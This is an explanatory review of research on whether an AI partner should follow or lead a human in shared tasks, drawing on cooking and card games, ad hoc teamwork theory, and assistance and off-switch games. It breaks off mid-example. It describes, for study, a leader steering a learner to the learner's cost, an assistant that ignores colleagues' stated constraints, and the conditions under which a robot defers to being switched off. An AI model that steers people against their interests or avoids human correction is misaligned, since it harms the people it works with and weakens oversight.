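# When an AI partner should follow the human and when it should lead

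## The question, the terms and the two test games

Many tasks that a person and an AI system share allow more than one plan, and often a plan works only if both partners keep to it. The system can follow, by choosing actions that fit the person's current plan, or lead, by choosing actions meant to move the person to a different one. Roboticists have faced this choice with robots that carry and assemble things alongside people. Machine-learning researchers study it mostly in cooperative games, where one shared score measures how well the pair did.

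### Onions or tomatoes

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe a kitchen game in which two cooks earn points by serving soup. A soup made from three onions or three tomatoes earns the pair 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 ticks of the game clock and onion soup in 20, but tomato soup is slower overall because the tomatoes are far away and the extra walking takes more time than the shorter cooking saves. Suppose one cook is a person and the other an AI, and the person fetches a tomato and puts it in the pot. Perhaps they looked only at the cooking time, or perhaps they dislike onions.

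An AI that has worked out the faster recipe can still follow, by fetching the second tomato and later a dish to serve the soup in. To lead, it might wait until the pot is empty and drop in an onion before the person gets back, so that the next tomato would ruin the soup. It can also start with a smaller step and probe, that is, act so that the person's response shows what they can or will do. For example, it could set an onion on the counter beside the person. If they carry it to the pot, they have shown some willingness to change recipe. If they walk past, the AI has lost a few ticks and learned a little, though the person may not have noticed the onion. If the person keeps bringing tomatoes, the AI can yield, which means giving up the attempt to lead and returning to the person's plan. Yielding late wastes time here, because once two onions are in the pot, somebody has to finish that soup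 before the pot can be used for tomatoes.

Deference is letting the person's choice stand when the AI would have chosen otherwise. If the person chooses tomatoes, an AI that prefers onions but fetches tomatoes is both following and deferring. An AI that would have picked tomatoes anyway is only following. Initiative means acting, proposing or committing before the person has asked or acted, and an AI can show it whether leading or following. For example, a cook who has a dish ready before the soup is done shows initiative while following someone else's plan.

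Whether the AI should follow or lead depends on what it knows, compared with the person, about the task, the person's goal and whether the person will adapt. The AI may well know more about the task if it has the walking distances right. But if it learned in a kitchen with a different floor plan, it could steer the person away from the better recipe every time. The person nearly always knows more about their own goal. Onions serve them better if they want points, but if they want to cook tomatoes, the extra points are no reason to stop. Adaptability is the probability that a partner switches to the plan the agent is showing, and both sides may start without knowing it. An adaptive partner changes its behaviour in response to the agent's, while a rigid partner keeps to one way of doing the task whatever the agent does.

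An AI partner needs to know what the person wants, whether they will switch, and how much of the game remains. A favorable answer to one of these doesn't make up for not knowing another. Leading helps when the person wants points and will switch to onions, provided enough of the game remains to recover the time lost in switching. If the person wants points but keeps bringing tomatoes, the AI's onions end up in mixed soups, which are worse than slow tomato soup. A highly adaptable person who likes tomatoes may go along with the onions, and the score will rise, but they will get less of what they came for.

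### Leader and assistant, or equal partners

Roboticists often describe the choice using two models of teamwork. In a leader-assistant team, one member is in charge, like a surgeon working with a nurse who hands over instruments. *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (Shah, Wiken and colleagues, 2011) defines an equal-partner team as one in which each member chooses their own actions and timing within set limits and expects the others to do the same. The members don't negotiate beforehand over who will do what.

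*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) restates the two models in terms of reward, the quantity an agent tries to maximize. The robot looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that gives the highest expected total of its reward Rᴿ, given what the human is likely to do. In a leader-assistant team, the robot adopts the human's reward as its own (Rᴿ = Rᴴ) and has to learn it where it is unknown. In an equal-partner team, the two rewards differ (Rᴿ ≠ Rᴴ), and the robot may guide the human towards what it computes to be a better way of doing the job.

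The best argument for the leader-assistant model comes from assembly work. The job sets tolerances and completion times, but Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that many of the details depend on how the individual mechanic likes to work. For those details, the robot has no better alternative to lead the mechanic towards. The argument for equal partners is that a robot may have information the person lacks, and always following the person wastes that advantage.

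Comparing Rᴿ with Rᴴ makes the problem easier to compute, but it treats two kinds of disagreement as the same. The person who dislikes onions and the person who overlooked the walk both have an Rᴴ that favours tomatoes, but only the second would thank the AI for leading. Equal authority, as Shah and colleagues use the term, is authority over one's own actions, which is weaker than a licence to steer someone else's.

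A robot doesn't have to decide in advance whether to lead or follow. In an example from Nikolaidis and colleagues, a user steers an assistive arm by joystick towards the left-hand of two bottles, but the robot's reward is higher for the right-hand one, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The arm first moves straight ahead, towards neither bottle, to test how the user responds. If the user moves the joystick to match the arm, the robot leads on to the right-hand bottle. If the user keeps pushing left, the robot follows, to keep the user's trust. The robot uses these responses to estimate the user's adaptability with a bounded-memory model, in which people consider only the robot's recent moves and switch plans with some probability.

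### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the soup kitchen, a research version of the video game Overcooked built to make coordination difficult. Two cooks stand on a small grid among onion and dish dispensers, pots, counters and a serving point. At each step a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it, and both then receive 20 points. They can't send messages, but each can see the whole kitchen, including the other cook, so they have to communicate through movements and objects. Some versions, including the one in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), use tomatoes instead of onions.

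Scores from different layouts are not comparable, so studies report each layout separately. Carroll and colleagues designed the first five layouts below, and Yu and colleagues added the last two.

| Layout | What it asks of the cooks |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Keep out of each other's way in a tight shared space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Take the jobs that each cook's position makes quick |
| Coordination Ring | Travel between two corners without blocking the path |
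| Forced Coordination | Pass items across, since neither cook can serve a dish alone |
| Counter Circuit | Hand onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |
| Distant Tomato | Settle on onion or tomato soup |
| Many Orders | Fill three pots with three kinds of soup |

A pair can fail in such a kitchen even when both cooks know the rules perfectly, simply because the AI wrongly predicts what the person will do. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it best for the person to add the onion and for the AI to serve the soup, but the person is evidently going for a dish. An AI that expects optimal play will predict that the person is about to turn round, so it will keep heading for a dish itself, and both cooks will be trying to serve the same soup.

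Everything in the original kitchen is visible, so the cooks might never need to communicate. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits how far each cook can see and adds hidden information, so that one cook may have to work out the current recipe from what the other does.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Each player holds four or five cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own.

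On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared tokens, names a colour or a number, and points out every matching card in one other player's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that fits no stack. If the team loses all three lives, it scores zero. Otherwise it scores one point for every card on the stacks, up to 25.

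According to Bard and colleagues, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards the team has to play, so players also infer information from why a teammate chose a particular hint. For example, a player who is told early on that one of their cards is red will usually take it to be playable, since the teammate had little other reason to mention it.

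Experienced players also use a more advanced move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2, and Carl assumes it fits a stack. Ben, who plays before Carl, can see that it is the red 2 and that nobody has played a red 1, so Carl is about to waste the card. Ben reasons that Ann would have given this hint only if he held the red 1 himself, so he plays his newest card, and Carl's 2 then fits. The hint uses one token and leads to two plays, but the players would have lost a life if Ben had not known to look at his newest card.

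### Conventions, and partners who have never met

Ben relied on a convention, which is one of several ways to do a joint task and works only if both partners use it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) introduces the idea with the everyday example of driving on the right. A simple convention in Hanabi is to discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest (*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, 2019). Players on the website hanab.live share a large body of conventions, called the H-group conventions, which *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes as a collection of techniques that people learn, combine and adapt. Programs that train together can arrive at conventions that no newcomer would guess. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was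 playable.

An agent has a reason to lead because some conventions lead to higher rewards than others. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a new chef, who can work out how the kitchen already runs and fit in, or reassign the jobs and hope the other cooks can adapt.

The best response to a partner is the behaviour that scores highest given how that partner behaves. If a cook only ever fetches tomatoes, the best response is to cook tomatoes, even though onions are the better recipe. If a cook adds more of whatever is already in the pot, the best response is to start with an onion. So following can be the best response to one person and leading the best response to another.

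Designers rarely know an agent's partner in advance, so they often train the agent with a set of simulated partners, called a training population. For example, the population might contain five cooks who make only onion soup and five who make only tomato soup. Let J(π, π′) be the expected score when policy π plays with partner π′. The best response to the population is the policy π with the highest average J over partners drawn from it. That policy may score lower with any one partner than a policy specialised for that partner, because it has to spend part of the game finding out who the partner is.

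In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show why such an agent can fail with a new partner. Two players each pull a lever without consulting, and they score a point only if they pull the same one. One agent might settle on the fourth lever in self-play and score every time, while another, trained separately, settles on the seventh. If these two agents play together, they score nothing. Testing agents with partners they did not train with is called cross-play. Researchers often put the scores of many such pairings in a square table, the cross-play matrix, with the self-play scores along its diagonal.

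Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they cooperate well at first meeting. Suppose one of the ten levers is now worth 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who choose at random among the nine better levers match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out by reasoning alone, so they should pull it. This works if the partner reasons the same way, and Hu and colleagues assume that the partner's designers prepared it for the same problem. Sriraman and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for people, who often settle on conventions from their own history even when a neutral choice exists.

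Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement, whatever their training. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, give the example of a drop-in soccer match, where strangers may assume a fast player is a good striker and plan their play around that guess. They class zero-shot coordination as the special case in which every agent has the same reward. Dizdarević and colleagues instead define it by training, limiting it to partners that come from the same training algorithm. Real strangers sometimes fall in between. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, note that people who have never practised together may still agree on a convention before they start, such as how to read hints in Hanabi or who goes in goal.

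An agent in an ad hoc team does not control its teammates, meaning that it cannot change their policies or how they learn. It can still influence what they do if their policies react to its actions. Mirsky and colleagues list leading such teammates as an established way for an agent to choose its own actions.

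## Theory of leading a partner who adapts

Leading usually lowers the payoff at first, because the partner is still following the old plan when the agent starts the new one. Researchers have studied when the later gain outweighs this early loss, using games small enough to write as a table. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) set out the basic case in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*. In each round, two agents, A and B, choose their actions at the same moment, and both receive the payoff in the cell where their choices meet.

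| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **A plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

A and B have been playing a0 and b0, which scores 25 points a round, although a2 and b2 would score 40. B may not know all the payoffs, or may not trust A to play a2. The two cannot talk, and the designer controls only A. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two rovers on Mars. Nobody can reprogram the old rover, but it adjusts how it explores when it sees what other robots do. The new rover knows more about the planet and has to use its own movements to draw the old one towards the better areas.

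B remembers only A's last action and plays the best response to it, which is b0 after a0, b1 after a1 and b2 after a2. If B instead always played b0, A could do no better than playing a0.

### The cheapest route

A can jump straight to a2. B is still playing b0 in that round, so the pair earns nothing, but B then switches to b2 and they earn 40 in each later round. Alternatively, A can play a1 first, which earns them 10 while B is still playing b0. In the next round, A moves to a2 while B responds to the earlier a1 with b1, so they earn 33. After that, they earn 40 per round.

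Stone and colleagues compare routes by adding up how far each round falls short of 40, starting with the current round, which falls short by 15. The total shortfall is 15 + 40 = 55 for the jump and 15 + 30 + 7 = 52 for the gradual route through a1. The gradual route takes a round longer but has the smaller total because B's halfway action happens to go well with a2.

For larger tables, Stone and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. It works here because B's next action depends only on A's current one. The lowest cost from any cell is therefore that cell's own shortfall plus the lowest cost among the cells A can move to next:

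C(aᵢ, bⱼ) = (m* − mᵢⱼ) + min over a of C(a, BR(aᵢ))

Here mᵢⱼ is the payoff in the cell, m* is the highest payoff in the table, and BR(aᵢ) is B's best response to aᵢ. The program starts at the best cell, a2 with b2, where the loss is 0, and works outwards. One step away, the loss is 7 from a2 with b1 and 40 from a2 with b0. Two steps away, it is 30 + 7 = 37 from a1 with b0 and 15 + 40 = 55 from a0 with b0. A third pass finds a path from a0 with b0 with a smaller loss, 15 + 37 = 52, and a fourth pass would not reduce any of the losses further.

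If A has x actions and B has y, the best route takes at most min(x, y) steps, counting the starting round, so the program can stop early. If A played the same action twice on the way, B would respond identically both times, so A could cut out everything in between. A similar argument applies to B's actions. Because of this limit, the running time grows only with the cube of the number of actions. Stone and colleagues constructed tables where the best route takes the full min(x, y) steps, but such tables seem to be rare. In 1,000 random ten-by-ten tables, the best route never took more than five steps. In 928 of those tables, though, a gradual route from at least one starting point lost less payoff than jumping straight to the best action.

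The problem becomes much harder if B responds to several of A's past actions. B then expects A to choose each action as often as it appears in B's memory, so the program needs a separate entry for every history B might remember. If A has x actions, B has y, and B remembers m moves, the program needs xᵐ × y entries, or a million for ten actions each and a five-move memory. In 30 seconds on a laptop, the 2009 program could solve a 60-by-60 table for a one-move memory but only a four-by-four table for a five-move memory. Agmon and Stone (2012), in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, proved that finding the maximum length of the best route is NP-hard for longer memories, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

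A longer memory can also change which route is best. If B remembers three moves, A has to play a2 twice before B leaves b0, and the jump costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. The gradual route takes two rounds of a1 and three of a2 and costs 15 + 60 + 21 = 96, so the jump now wins by a point. (The 2009 paper prints 106 for the gradual route, because it enters the first round's payoff of 25 where the shortfall of 15 belongs.)

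If B sometimes acts at random, A should consider all the payoffs in the row it ends up in, as well as the best cell. In one of Stone and colleagues' examples, A should aim for a cell worth 100 if B acts randomly in no more than 30% of rounds. At 40%, A should aim for a cell worth 99, because the other payoffs in that row are higher on average.

### When the partner may not adapt

So far, A has known how B responds and has had plenty of rounds to recover its losses. Suppose instead that T rounds remain and A does not know whether B adapts. With probability p, B is adaptive and has a one-move memory. Otherwise B is rigid and always plays b0. Stone and colleagues do not work out this case, so the arithmetic below is an addition to their example.

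If A keeps to a0, the pair earns 25T whichever kind of partner B is. Now suppose A leads through a1 and then a2, and yields if B is still on b0 in the second round. With an adaptive B, the pair earns 10 + 33 + 40(T − 2), or 40T − 37. With a rigid B, it earns 10 + 0 + 25(T − 2), or 25T − 40. Leading therefore gains 15T − 37 in the first case and loses 40 in the second. It beats staying put when

p(15T − 37) > 40(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 40/(15T + 3).

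A can also test B more cautiously. It can play a1 for a second round and move to a2 only if B responds with b1. Or it can play a1 once, return to a0, and commit to leading only if it sees B respond.

| A's moves | Gain if B is adaptive | Loss if B is rigid | Break-even p, T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, then a2 | 15T − 37 | 40 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| a1 twice, then a2 | 15T − 47 | 30 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
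| a1 once, back to a0, then lead | 15T − 106 | 15 | never | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The break-even probability falls as T grows because A loses points on the attempt only once, while success brings 15 extra points in every later round. With 20 rounds left, A should try to lead even if its partner probably won't respond. With five left, it should try only if the chance of a response is at least slightly better than even, and with two left it shouldn't try. An agent that knows nothing else about its partner should therefore try to lead early.

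The loss stays small only because A yields. If A kept playing a2 against a rigid partner, it would lose 25 points in every round. The cautious tests limit the loss further, but they delay the gain. When p is below one half, holding a1 for a second round is better than going straight on, and when p is below about 0.2, the single probe is better still.

With a two-round test, A can also mistake a slow partner for a rigid one. A partner with a three-move memory would still be playing b0 in the second round, so A would give up and return to a0. In the third round, the partner would respond to A's earlier moves by playing b1, and the pair would earn 1 point. The accuracy of the break-even formula therefore depends on how well A estimates an adaptive partner's reaction time.

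### More teammates, and mistakes about them

With a single best-responding partner, A can always reach the best joint action by playing its own part and waiting. Agmon and Stone show that this fails with two such partners. In their example, the team gets 20 if A plays a1, B plays b1 and C plays c1. B and C are currently playing b0 and c0, which gives the team 8 when A plays a1. If only B switched, the team would get 4, and if only C switched, it would get 6. Each responds to the other's last action, so neither switches. A has no action that changes this, so the team can get at most 8.

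The leader's task is then to find the best repeating cycle of joint actions that it can bring the team into, and the path there that gives up the least payoff. Agmon and Stone search a graph in which each joint action is a point with arrows to the joint actions that could follow it. When the partners remember one move, the search time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Adding a second leader can help but is not guaranteed to, because the team may still be unable to reach the best joint action as long as at least two teammates only respond.

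The partner might also be a leader. Agmon and Stone consider a team of two agents, A and B, in which B could be a best responder, a leader who assumes A is also a leader, or a leader who assumes A is a best responder. In their five-action example, where the three types are equally likely, planning for a best responder gives the lowest expected cost (14, compared with 14.6 and 18.6 when planning for the other types). It also gives the lowest worst-case cost (17, compared with 22 and 28).

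*Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams* (Agmon, Barrett and Stone, 2014) describes a four-agent game in which it is not safe to assume that a partner is simple. Agent A wrongly takes one capable teammate for a best responder, and their mismatched moves send the other two into a cycle where the payoff alternates between 1 and 6. The team averages 3.5 a round instead of 20, and cannot leave the cycle even after A discovers the mistake. If every payoff outside the best cycle is close to zero, such a mistake can lose the team nearly everything it could have earned.

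Agmon and colleagues call the moment before such a mistake a point of no return. Their algorithm, REACT, looks for these points and at each one picks the action with the highest expected long-run payoff. It considers the payoff lost along the way only when the long-run payoffs are equal. In the four-agent game, if the teammate whose role is uncertain has a 0.8 probability of being a leader, the better action at the point of no return has an expected payoff of 16.7 a round, compared with 6.8 for the other action.

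It is unclear how often a wrong assumption about a teammate's type matters in practice. Agmon and colleagues generated 10 million random games with four agents, three actions each and four possible types of teammate. A wrong assumption kept the team from its best cycle in between 88 and about 74,000 games, depending on the teammate's actual type and the type A assumed. That is less than 1% of games in every case. They caution that random tables may not resemble real tasks. In a random table, the leader can steer the team to almost any cell, while a kitchen or an assembly line may offer fewer ways to recover from a wrong assumption.

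### No method works with every adaptive partner

An agent that doesn't know how its partner adapts could try to learn it during the game. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether any learning method can be sure to succeed. Their agent, Alice, knows the payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob, and the game never ends. They compare her long-run average payoff with what she would have earned by using the best of a few simple strategies, such as "always a1", from the start:

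regret = max over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

V is the average payoff, π is Alice's strategy, φ is Bob's, and e ranges over the simple strategies. The comparison takes into account that Bob would have behaved differently if Alice had behaved differently.

Their first example shows how one early move can do permanent damage. Alice and Bob earn 2 points if they match (a1 with b1, or a2 with b2) and nothing if they mismatch. Bob also has a safe action, b3, which always gives 1. One possible Bob plays b1 until Alice plays a2, then switches to b3 forever. Another plays b2 until Alice plays a1, then also switches to b3 forever. Game theorists call these strategies grim triggers. Alice could earn 2 a round with either Bob if she knew which one she faced, but any first move would set off one of the two. The best she can do is toss a coin, for an expected 1.5 against each.

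Few teammates would punish a single mistake forever, although Loftin and Oliehoek think it reasonable to imagine a partner who switches to a safe strategy after a bad start. They then ask what Alice can do if Bob always forgives mistakes. Earlier learning methods came with guarantees for "flexible" partners, with whom Alice can judge any simple strategy by trying it for some fixed number of rounds, whatever has happened before.

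That assumption excludes some ordinary partners. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning, Bob plays the best response to the record of all Alice's past actions. Suppose such a partner has seen a0 100 times in Stone and colleagues' table. It will switch to b2 only after it has seen a2 63 times. If Alice tried a2 for only 50 rounds, she would wrongly conclude that it never works. A partner that has seen a0 1,000 times will need to see a2 626 times, so no fixed trial length is long enough for every history.

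Loftin and Oliehoek therefore replace flexibility with a weaker condition. An "open-ended" Bob may take any amount of time to come round, but if Alice commits to a simple strategy for good, its long-run average payoff will be the same whatever she did earlier. Fictitious play meets this condition in games with a shared payoff. Their main theorem says that it is still not enough. For every N of 3 or more, there is a game with N actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1 such that, whatever learning method Alice uses, some open-ended Bob leaves her with

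regret ≥ ½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. The guaranteed loss is just under 0.06 a round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

The proof uses a game like the one with the levers, in which the pair scores 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that Alice's method eventually settles on one action. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, and from then on he matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. She will usually have settled on a different action, so she will match him only by chance.

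Now suppose Alice never stops exploring. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action and plays at random until that time has passed. He would match her if she stayed longer, but she almost never does. She would earn the full score by keeping to any single action, but she never finds this out. Bob can use both tricks against a method that sometimes settles and sometimes keeps exploring, and the bound in the theorem comes from combining them.

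Both of these Bobs need to know Alice's learning method in detail, so Alice is unlikely to meet either one as a teammate. For methods that may either settle or keep exploring forever, a computer may not even be able to carry out Bob's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. An agent may still do well with most of the partners it meets, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all of them. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume something about why partners adapt.

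Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two such assumptions, which they call rational adaptation. In the first, Bob chooses the simplest of the strategies that do best against what he expects Alice to play. If he is certain that she will always play a1, he has no reason to prepare a grim trigger, because "always b1" does equally well and is simpler. If he thinks a1 and a2 are equally likely, adapting is rational. The second assumption limits how deeply Bob reasons. Partners at level 0 play fixed strategies, those at level 1 adapt to fixed strategies, and those at higher levels reason about partners who adapt. Other researchers had already applied a similar idea by training agents level by level. The 2022 paper proves no guarantees under either assumption.

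### Partners who cooperate among themselves

Later work starts from the fact that people already cooperate with one another. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) defines a "socially intelligent" group by two properties. Each member is consistent, meaning that over the whole game they earn nearly as much as they would have by repeating the single best action against what their partner did. Any two members are also compatible, meaning that together they do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone.

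*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows why a newcomer needs its partners to be both consistent and compatible. Two consistent agents can get stuck on a plan that gives each a payoff of 1 when another plan would give each 2, because neither gains by switching alone. Agents who are compatible but not consistent may act as grim triggers, treating an outsider arbitrarily badly after one wrong move.

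Even together, the two properties don't ensure success at a first meeting. The group's members may open with a handshake, a sequence of moves from which each learns what the other wants. If a newcomer gets it wrong, the partner falls back on looking after their own payoff and stops signaling. The AI therefore has to watch members of the group play with each other beforehand.

Loftin and colleagues propose that the AI follow first and lead afterwards. At the start of the game, the AI imitates a member of the group, so that the partner cooperates and the pair settles into a good joint pattern. The AI then commits to a fixed mix of actions, chosen so that the partner's best response gives them a payoff at least about as high as the opening pattern did. A consistent partner will either continue as before or move to something better for them. Loftin and colleagues call this second stage coercive,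 but they judge it by altruistic regret, which measures how far the partner's payoff falls below what they would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for them.

Following for only part of the game greatly reduces how much the AI has to observe. In the paper's bound, the amount of data grows with N^(2(t+1)), where N is the number of actions and t is the number of rounds the AI has to imitate. With two actions, that factor is 256 for three rounds of imitation and more than four trillion for 20. This reduction depends on the partner's consistency, because the AI can safely stop imitating only if the partner will respond sensibly to whatever the AI does next.

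### Different payoffs and real people

In Stone and colleagues' table, A and B share a single payoff and A knows it, so moving B to b2 is good for B by definition. The same technique works just as well when the leader and the partner want different things. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that a leader can steer any consistent learner by playing one strategy forever, because the learner eventually settles on its best response. The leader picks the strategy that is best for itself, and the learner may end up worse off than if the leader had played a different one.

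The leader also has to know what the partner wants, which is often hard to find out. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that a leader who does not know the learner's payoffs has no method that works with every consistent learner. This holds even when the leader has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities, because the learner can behave in a way that hides which one is true. In some cases where the leader knows more about how the learner updates its choices, it can succeed by working out the payoffs from the learner's responses.

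People are also unlikely to respond in the way these models require. Loftin and colleagues doubted in 2023 that people follow anything like the learning rules that guarantee consistency. They thought it more realistic to assume that people form a picture of their partner and act on it. B in the table always notices what A did but never considers why. A person in the soup kitchen may overlook the onion, take it for a mistake, or see that the AI is trying to change the recipe and resent it.

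A person can also stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to the next round's payoff. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) imagine a team lead who spends weeks teaching an AI assistant how to write to her colleagues and divide work among them. The assistant keeps sending curt messages and allocating tasks unfairly, even to colleagues who have told it about their personal constraints. The colleagues stop mentioning those constraints, the assistant doesn't ask, and the team lead eventually stops using it.

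## Theory of following a person whose goals are uncertain

In Stone and colleagues' table, A knew the value of every joint action. But an AI cooking with a person may know which soup scores more without knowing whether the person cares about the score. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a cooperative game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what it is.

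*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is what the human wants. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. This is the leader-assistant model with Rᴴ hidden from the assistant. The assistant gains nothing from getting its own way, so it has a reason to lead only if it thinks the person's current plan serves θ badly.

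When the assistant is uncertain about the person's goal, her actions affect the task and also give the assistant information about that goal. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she doesn't want soup, because she would have picked up tomatoes if she did.

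A robot can be impossible to correct if it assumes that people act as if they were working alone, and so misses such signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot each have one more block to add to a small stack. The person wants either two blocks at the side (goal 1) or one at the side and one on top (goal 2), and the robot gives goal 1 a probability of 0.25. Suppose the person puts a block at the side. For someone working alone, that is the only sensible move under goal 1 and one of two sensible moves under goal 2, so the robot raises the probability of goal 1 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4. This is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes goal 2. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a side block and again completes goal 2, so a person who wants goal 1 has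 no move that will achieve it.

A robot that expects people to signal would instead conclude from a side block that the person wants goal 1, because someone who wanted goal 2 would have started on top to make sure the robot finished correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning works in games where the person loses nothing by signalling and reasons almost perfectly. A less careful person who wanted goal 2 but happened to start at the side would get the wrong shape.

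### Letting the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot considers an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

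Without consulting the human, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from letting the human decide is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot would otherwise have acted, Δ equals the harm it expects the human to prevent.

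The soup kitchen gives a small numerical case. The AI is considering a switch to onions, which it believes is worth 10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise. When p is at least one half, switching without asking is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Letting a person who never errs decide is worth 10p, so the gain is 10(1 − p). Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Asking is then worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e), and the gain becomes

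10(p − e) − (20p − 10) = 10(1 − p − e)

| AI's confidence p | Gain if the person never errs | Gain if they err 10% of the time | Gain if they err 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the AI should let the person decide if the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong.

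Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. The human allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choice depends strongly on U. The second term is the robot's expected loss if it were overruled at random. This is why a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

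Making a robot as unsure as possible about the person's goals can secure deference, but it makes the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An excessively uncertain robot is bad at choosing which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

The result also requires the human to know everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system. The AI knows which system its deletion code is for, but can't tell the person. Matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which is worth −5, and old code fails harmlessly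 on the new system, which is worth −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

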